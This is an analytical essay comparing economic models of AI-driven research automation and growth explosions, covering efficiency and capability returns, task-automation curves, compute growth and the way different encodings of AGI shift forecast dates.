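When AI can do half the tasks, having ten times as many digital researchers increases capacity by only about a quarter, because the tasks left to humans limit capacity. With 10,000 digital researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds no capacity, because the company is already making full use of all its researchers.

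In the long run, capacity therefore grows at the slower of two rates, that of the number of digital researchers and that of the ceiling set by human-only tasks. To sustain an explosion, both have to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas, β. Tadepalli also includes λ, which is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The conditions are:

Efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

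Capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns measure how many times the number of digital researchers doubles when cumulative research doubles, so returns of 1.5 mean 1.5 doublings. Capability returns measure doublings of the ceiling in the same way. Only the lower of the two returns matters for long-run growth, so very fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly identifies the share of research tasks that AI does, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks as the main determinants of how much AI can speed up a field.

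Aghion and colleagues made automation depend on time, whereas Tadepalli makes it depend on technology. Faster AI progress therefore speeds up automation, which allows a growth explosion even though people always keep some of the tasks.

### Measuring the two returns

The technology level A has no natural unit, but it cancels out if we compare growth rates over the same period. Efficiency returns are then the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

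Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous rate of 0.86. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, which implies a 3.2-fold improvement a year. The rest goes to two studies of training efficiency and a third that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. The weighted average growth rate is 0.92, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

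Capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli estimates them from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he estimates this fraction at 60%. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

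Both estimates have wide 95% intervals, 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases, capability alone in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, much of which is poor, and he stresses that it isn't the probability of an explosion.

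He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. This finding is less certain than it sounds, because plausible changes to the inputs can bring capability returns below 1 too. In the table, only one or two inputs change at a time.

| Inputs | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 | 3.45 |
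| Efficiency from the cost of running open models only | 1.36 | 3.45 |
| Efficiency from scale-independent improvements only | 0.10 | 3.45 |
| Compute for experiments counted as research effort | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| σ = 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti | 1.07 | 1.9 |
| Each doubling of the horizon removes 30% of human work | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| Both of the last two changes | 1.07 | 0.77 |

The 30% is Tadepalli's own lower estimate, which includes tasks of one to four hours. His 60% comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. By early 2026, the best models already had horizons of about 12 hours. The estimate therefore extrapolates to months-long projects from tasks that AI can already do or nearly do.

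The Anthropic figures provide a rough check on Tadepalli's baseline, which implies that the human-only share of AI research falls by about 92% a year. At Anthropic, the share that AI did not complete by itself fell from 99% to 74% in five months, or about 50% a year. Using that rate in his formula lowers capability returns to 0.96. This estimate is probably too low, because automation was only just beginning and his formula describes the later stages, when mostly long tasks remain. It still suggests that capability returns may be much closer to the threshold than 3.45 implies.

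The timing of an explosion depends heavily on how far the returns exceed 1, and efficiency returns of 1.07 imply a very slow one. Each 1% of additional cumulative research raises the growth rate of AI technology by only 0.07%. Progress would take about eight years to double in speed and 17 to become infinitely fast, assuming that research starts at its recent pace, that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and that the long-run formula applies immediately. At 2.21, the top of the interval for the lower of the two returns, it would become infinitely fast in about a year. Chan and colleagues, who assume full automation and returns of 1.2 to 1.9, calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years.

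### A level, a shock or a speed

These models represent automated research as a level (the 13% threshold), a shock (the six-year simulation), or a speed (Tadepalli's μ).

A level of automation is the easiest measure to compare with data, at least in principle, but it doesn't capture how the economy got there or what happens next. Two companies may both have automated half of their research, but if the human share is halving every year at one and falling by 1.7% a year at the other, their prospects are very different. This difference in speed doesn't matter when σ is 1, because a fixed level of automation can then sustain an explosion by itself, but it does matter with weak links (σ < 1), because a fixed level is then not enough.

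Modelling AGI as a shock is closest to the ordinary idea of AGI as an event. Unlike a level, a shock produces a duration, but the modeller has to get the starting date elsewhere. It also leaves out the period before full automation, when AI is already speeding up research. By the time software research is fully automated, AI and the economy may be growing much faster than the recent trends used for the calibration.

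We can describe that approach by its speed, which we can begin to measure before automation is complete. We can also use the speed to date any milestone short of 100%. Starting from Anthropic's 26% in August 2026, AI would reach 99% of research tasks in a little under two years at Tadepalli's baseline rate and in about six years at the rate observed at Anthropic. AI never reaches 100% at either rate, so his model can't provide the starting date that the six-year simulation needs. He recommends a different model for anyone who expects full automation of AI research.

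Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this obstacle as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough.

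Another omission works in the opposite direction, because an AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts in his model only as a more efficient worker on that one task. Ord makes a similar point about models that measure AI by its computational efficiency. These models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but developers who can also make AI more intelligent may progress faster than the models predict.

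## One milestone, several dates: a worked comparison

The published models differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their dates how much of the disagreement comes from how they encode AGI. To find out, we can put several encodings into the same simple economy, with the same path of compute growth. The dates that follow are illustrations and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

### The common path

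As in *GATE*, the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 eFLOP at the start of 2025, and T is 10^36.5 eFLOP. The size of the largest run grows tenfold a year, so it reaches T after 10.8 years, in late 2035. Ordinary capital stays fixed, every automated task has unlimited machines, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Output depends on the labour composite raised to the power 0.65.

The composite is then always at its ceiling, so output is proportional to (1 − f)^(−0.65/(1 − σ)), and its growth rate is:

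Growth = 0.65/(1 − σ) × (df/dt)/(1 − f)

The last factor is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. Its multiplier is 1.65 at σ ≈ 0.61 and 0.93 at σ = 0.3.

The 30% threshold refers to the growth rate at a given moment, which compounds to 35% if sustained for a year. Defining the threshold as 30% growth over a full year would make three of the dates in the next table about five months earlier and leave the rest unchanged.

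Tenfold annual growth is a slightly cautious assumption. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 14- to 20-fold growth a year. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The common path reaches that level only at the start of 2026, after Grok 4's release.

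### Four encodings

The simplest encoding is a step. AI automates nothing new until a training run reaches T, and then it automates everything. GATE produces this step if the FLOP gap is zero.

GATE's curve starts at 10% of tasks and rises in a straight line over 5.94 orders of magnitude (OOM). Davidson's curve starts at zero and rises from 20% to 100% of tasks over 4 OOM.

The fourth encoding is a power-law tail, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses for research tasks. Here it rises above 10% when GATE's curve does, and both reach 50% in mid-2032. Matching GATE's curve at those two points requires each tenfold increase in compute to automate a fifth of the tasks humans still do. Some tasks always remain, so AGI never arrives.

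Dates are in decimal years, so 2030.3 is around April 2030.

| Encoding | AI can do every task | Growth passes 30%, σ ≈ 0.61 | f at that date | Growth passes 30%, σ = 0.3 | f at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at T | 2035.8 | 2035.8 | jumps to 100% | 2035.8 | jumps to 100% |
| GATE's curve | 2035.8 | 2030.3 | 17% | 2032.7 | 53% |
| Davidson's curve | 2035.8 | 2031.8 | 20% | 2033.3 | 46% |
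| Power-law tail | never | 2029.9 | 10% | never | – |

Three of the encodings give exactly the same AGI date, but at σ ≈ 0.61 their acceleration dates differ by up to five and a half years. The tail encoding, which has no AGI date, has the earliest acceleration date.

GATE's curve is a straight ramp that ends at 100%, so machines take over the remaining tasks at a rate of one divided by the number of years left until AGI. At σ ≈ 0.61, growth is therefore 1.65 divided by the years left. It passes 30% when 5.5 years remain, compared with 3.1 years at σ = 0.3.

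The acceleration date does not depend on the width of the gap, provided that the ramp has already begun. GATE lets users set the gap anywhere from 40% to 80% of the distance to T, or 4.3 to 8.6 OOM on this path. At σ = 0.3, every value in that range gives an acceleration date of 2032.7, but the share of tasks automated by then rises from 36% with the narrowest gap to 68% with the widest. So two forecasters could disagree strongly about how much AI will be able to do in 2032 and still agree on when growth accelerates.

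Davidson's curve begins to rise within a month of GATE's and ends at the same point, but it steepens along the way. It adds 9 percentage points a year at first, 12 after f reaches 10%, and 17.5 after 20%. At σ ≈ 0.61, growth is 24% just before the 20% point and 36% just after it. The 2031.8 date is therefore partly an artifact of where the code changes slope, and with a smooth curve through the same points, growth would cross 30% at a slightly different time. The curve is straight from 50% to 100%. From mid-2033, when f is 50% on Davidson's curve and 65% on GATE's, growth is identical on the two curves.

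Growth on the tail curve is constant, at 37% for σ ≈ 0.61 and 21% for σ = 0.3, so whether this economy ever has explosive growth depends entirely on σ. In late 2035, when AI on the other curves can do every task, AI on the tail curve can do 76% of them, and it doesn't reach 99% until 2050.

The assumption that displaced workers move to other tasks matters nearly as much. If they never do, the multiplier falls from 1.65 to 1.0 at σ ≈ 0.61 and from 0.93 to 0.28 at σ = 0.3. The dates on GATE's curve become 2032.5 and 2034.9, and growth on the tail stays below 30% at either σ. Letting ordinary capital grow in step with the composite moves GATE's date at σ = 0.3 earlier, to about 2031.0.

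### Fixed and proportional gaps

Suppose new evidence lowers T to 10^32. The largest run then reaches T in 2031.3, but the date automation begins depends on whether the forecaster thinks of the gap as a number of OOM or as a fraction of the distance still to go. At the original T, both descriptions gave the same gap.

| Gap on GATE's curve, T = 10^32 | Automation begins | Growth passes 30%, σ ≈ 0.61 | Growth passes 30%, σ = 0.3 |
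|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the distance (3.47 OOM) | 2027.8 | 2027.8 | 2028.2 |
| Fixed at 5.94 OOM | 2025.4 | 2025.8 | 2028.2 |

The choice changes the acceleration date by two years at σ ≈ 0.61 but not at all at σ = 0.3, because there both ramps have begun by the time 3.1 years remain.

The fixed gap also implies that world output was growing at 30% a year by late 2025, which didn't happen, and that AI could do a third of all tasks by December 2026. The assumption of unlimited machines could be at fault, but a fixed gap this wide is hard to reconcile with such a low threshold anyway. Davidson points out that the gap can't be wider than the distance between today's largest run and T. Here that distance is 6.3 OOM at the start of 2025, and the fixed gap takes up almost all of it.

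Davidson's scenarios set the gap at a roughly constant fraction of the distance to T, although he doesn't define it that way. Measured from the largest run at the time he wrote, the gaps he pairs with his low, middle and high thresholds are 35%, 35% and 41% of that distance. His random draws also correlate the gap with T. Lowering T in his model without changing the gap therefore departs from his practice.

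A proportional gap also depends on when the simulation starts, which is a less obvious problem. If T is again 10^36.5 and GATE's curve restarts at the beginning of 2027, when the largest run on the common path uses 5 × 10^27 eFLOP, the distance to T shrinks to 8.8 OOM, and 55% of that is 4.84 OOM instead of 5.94. Automation then begins in 2031.0 instead of 2029.9, and at σ ≈ 0.61 the acceleration moves from 2030.3 to 2031.0. These dates change even though compute has grown exactly as expected. Anyone updating the starting point can avoid this by first converting the fraction into OOM and then keeping that number.

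### Slower growth in compute

Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year. The lowest row below uses 2.5-fold growth for hardware, spending and algorithms combined, the pace in Davidson's original model. All dates assume σ ≈ 0.61.

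| Annual growth of effective compute | AGI (and the step) | GATE's curve | Davidson's curve | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 2034.2 | 2029.1 | 2030.8 | 2029.1 |
| Tenfold | 2035.8 | 2030.3 | 2031.8 | 2029.9 |
| 7.5-fold | 2037.3 | 2031.8 | 2032.8 | 2030.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 2052.1 | 2046.6 | 2046.6 | never |

On GATE's curve, the acceleration comes 5.5 years before AGI at every rate of compute growth except the fastest, where the whole ramp lasts only five years. Slower compute growth delays both events equally. When compute grows 2.5-fold, GATE's and Davidson's curves give the same dates, because growth on each passes 30% on a straight segment leading to T.

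With a tail, economic growth is instead proportional to the growth rate of effective compute. It passes 30% only if effective compute grows at least 6.6-fold a year, and at 2.5-fold it is 15%. At σ = 0.3, passing 30% would require compute to grow 28-fold a year, which is faster than the recent trend. The pace of compute growth therefore affects only the date of an acceleration if T is finite, but determines whether one happens if there is a tail.

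### When machines are scarce

So far each automated task has had unlimited machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives what happens when they are limited, for a company that assigns researchers and AI to tasks as well as possible. The same algebra works for a whole economy. With L people, X digital workers and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ:

- if f is below X/(L + X), the composite is [f^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − f)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ);
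- if f is above X/(L + X), the composite is simply L + X.

When AI can do more tasks than the digital workers can fill, people go back to working on automated tasks, and one more digital worker adds exactly as much output as one more person. Output growth is then 0.65 times the growth rate of X times the digital workers' share of all workers. Neither f nor σ appears in this formula, so the way AGI is encoded no longer affects output growth.

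This comparison uses a labour force of 3.6 billion and GATE's estimate of 10^28 eFLOP a year for running AI at the start of 2025. GATE's estimate for the human brain is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so if every digital worker needs that much, the world starts with around 330,000 of them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. The comparison assumes that the number of digital workers grows at the 4.6-fold rate.

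| Compute per digital worker (eFLOP a year) | GATE's curve | Davidson's curve | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unlimited machines) | 2030.3 | 2031.8 | 2029.9 |
| 3 × 10^22 | 2031.0 | 2031.8 | 2030.9 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 2033.6 | 2033.6 | 2033.6 |

With brain-like running costs, scarcity delays the acceleration by at most a year at σ ≈ 0.61. With costs 100 times higher, the three curves give the same date, when digital workers make up 30% of all workers. The date is also the same at σ = 0.3, even for the tail, where growth with unlimited machines never exceeded 21%. By then, the scarcity of machines has left the economy far below its ceiling, so it grows quickly for about a year as it catches up.

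The bottom row is probably much more realistic for late automation than for early automation, because running costs in GATE rise so steeply with the difficulty of a task. There is already some sign of scarcity, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. However, the 4.6-fold figure leaves out algorithms that let a cheaper model do the same work, and including them would bring the bottom row forward.

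### When output pays for more compute

Epoch AI calls the loop from investment to compute to automation the core dynamic of GATE, but the common path omits it. A crude way to add it is to assume spending on compute rises in proportion to output, on top of the tenfold growth. Davidson's model has a similar link, in which 4 extra percentage points of output growth add 4 points to the growth of training budgets.

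The effect follows a simple rule. Each tenfold rise in output replaces one year of ordinary compute growth.

On GATE's curve with σ ≈ 0.61, growth now passes 30% as soon as the ramp begins, in 2029.9. The date of AGI changes more, from 2035.8 to 2033.6, because growth becomes infinite when AI can do 89% of tasks and T is then reached immediately. Davidson's curve gives 2031.6 for the acceleration and 2033.8 for AGI. With a step, output doesn't rise before T, so there is no extra output to reinvest and AGI still comes in 2035.8. On the tail, growth rises from 37% to 44%, or from 21% to 23% at σ = 0.3, which is still too slow. The same T therefore gives a different AGI date on each of the first three curves, and on the tail AGI never arrives.

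Infinite growth is an artefact, and most of the effect depends on spending turning into compute immediately. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. If extra output takes two years to become extra compute, the acceleration on GATE's curve returns to 2030.3 and AGI comes in 2035.2. This kind of feedback probably affects the start of an acceleration less than what follows. GATE's planner avoids the delay by spending before output rises.

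### What to state before moving a date between models

The safest thing to carry from one model to another is the whole path of f by year. A date alone is enough only if both models use a step. If a date is all there is, the forecaster should also state the following:

- The tasks it covers, and the year whose tasks and wages set the weights. Cognitive and physical automation can be years apart, as in Bara's example.

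- Whether AI is able to do the tasks, could replace everyone who does them, or has actually replaced them.

- Whether the milestone is 100% or some lower share. On the tail above, 76% and 99% are more than 14 years apart.

- The algorithms that define an effective FLOP. Epoch AI illustrates the idea with the original transformer as the reference. GATE counts software efficiency from the start of 2025, but it takes T from Cotra's forecast, which assumed 2020 algorithms, and its explanation of the value mentions no conversion. Davidson suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. In that case GATE's T is one OOM too high and its AGI date on the common path is a year too late. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those five years, the error is 2.4 OOM.

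- Whether T already allows for extra thinking time. With GATE's defaults, this allowance makes every task feasible two and a half years earlier on the common path.

- How much automation comes first. This means the starting share, the shape of the curve, and the gap in OOM, along with whether the gap should change when T does.

- What drives compute, and whether the date already includes AI's effect on research and investment. Someone who takes an AGI date from Davidson's model, works out the T that would give this date at a constant pace, and enters that T in a model with its own feedback will count the same speed-up twice.

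- Whether the date comes from one run or is a median of many. Davidson calculates the percentiles of each quantity separately, so his median date for AGI and his median growth rate two years earlier need not belong to the same simulated future.

- The assumptions that turn f into growth: σ, whether workers can move, how capital responds, how many machines there are, how long adoption takes, and whether "30%" means a momentary rate or growth over a full year.
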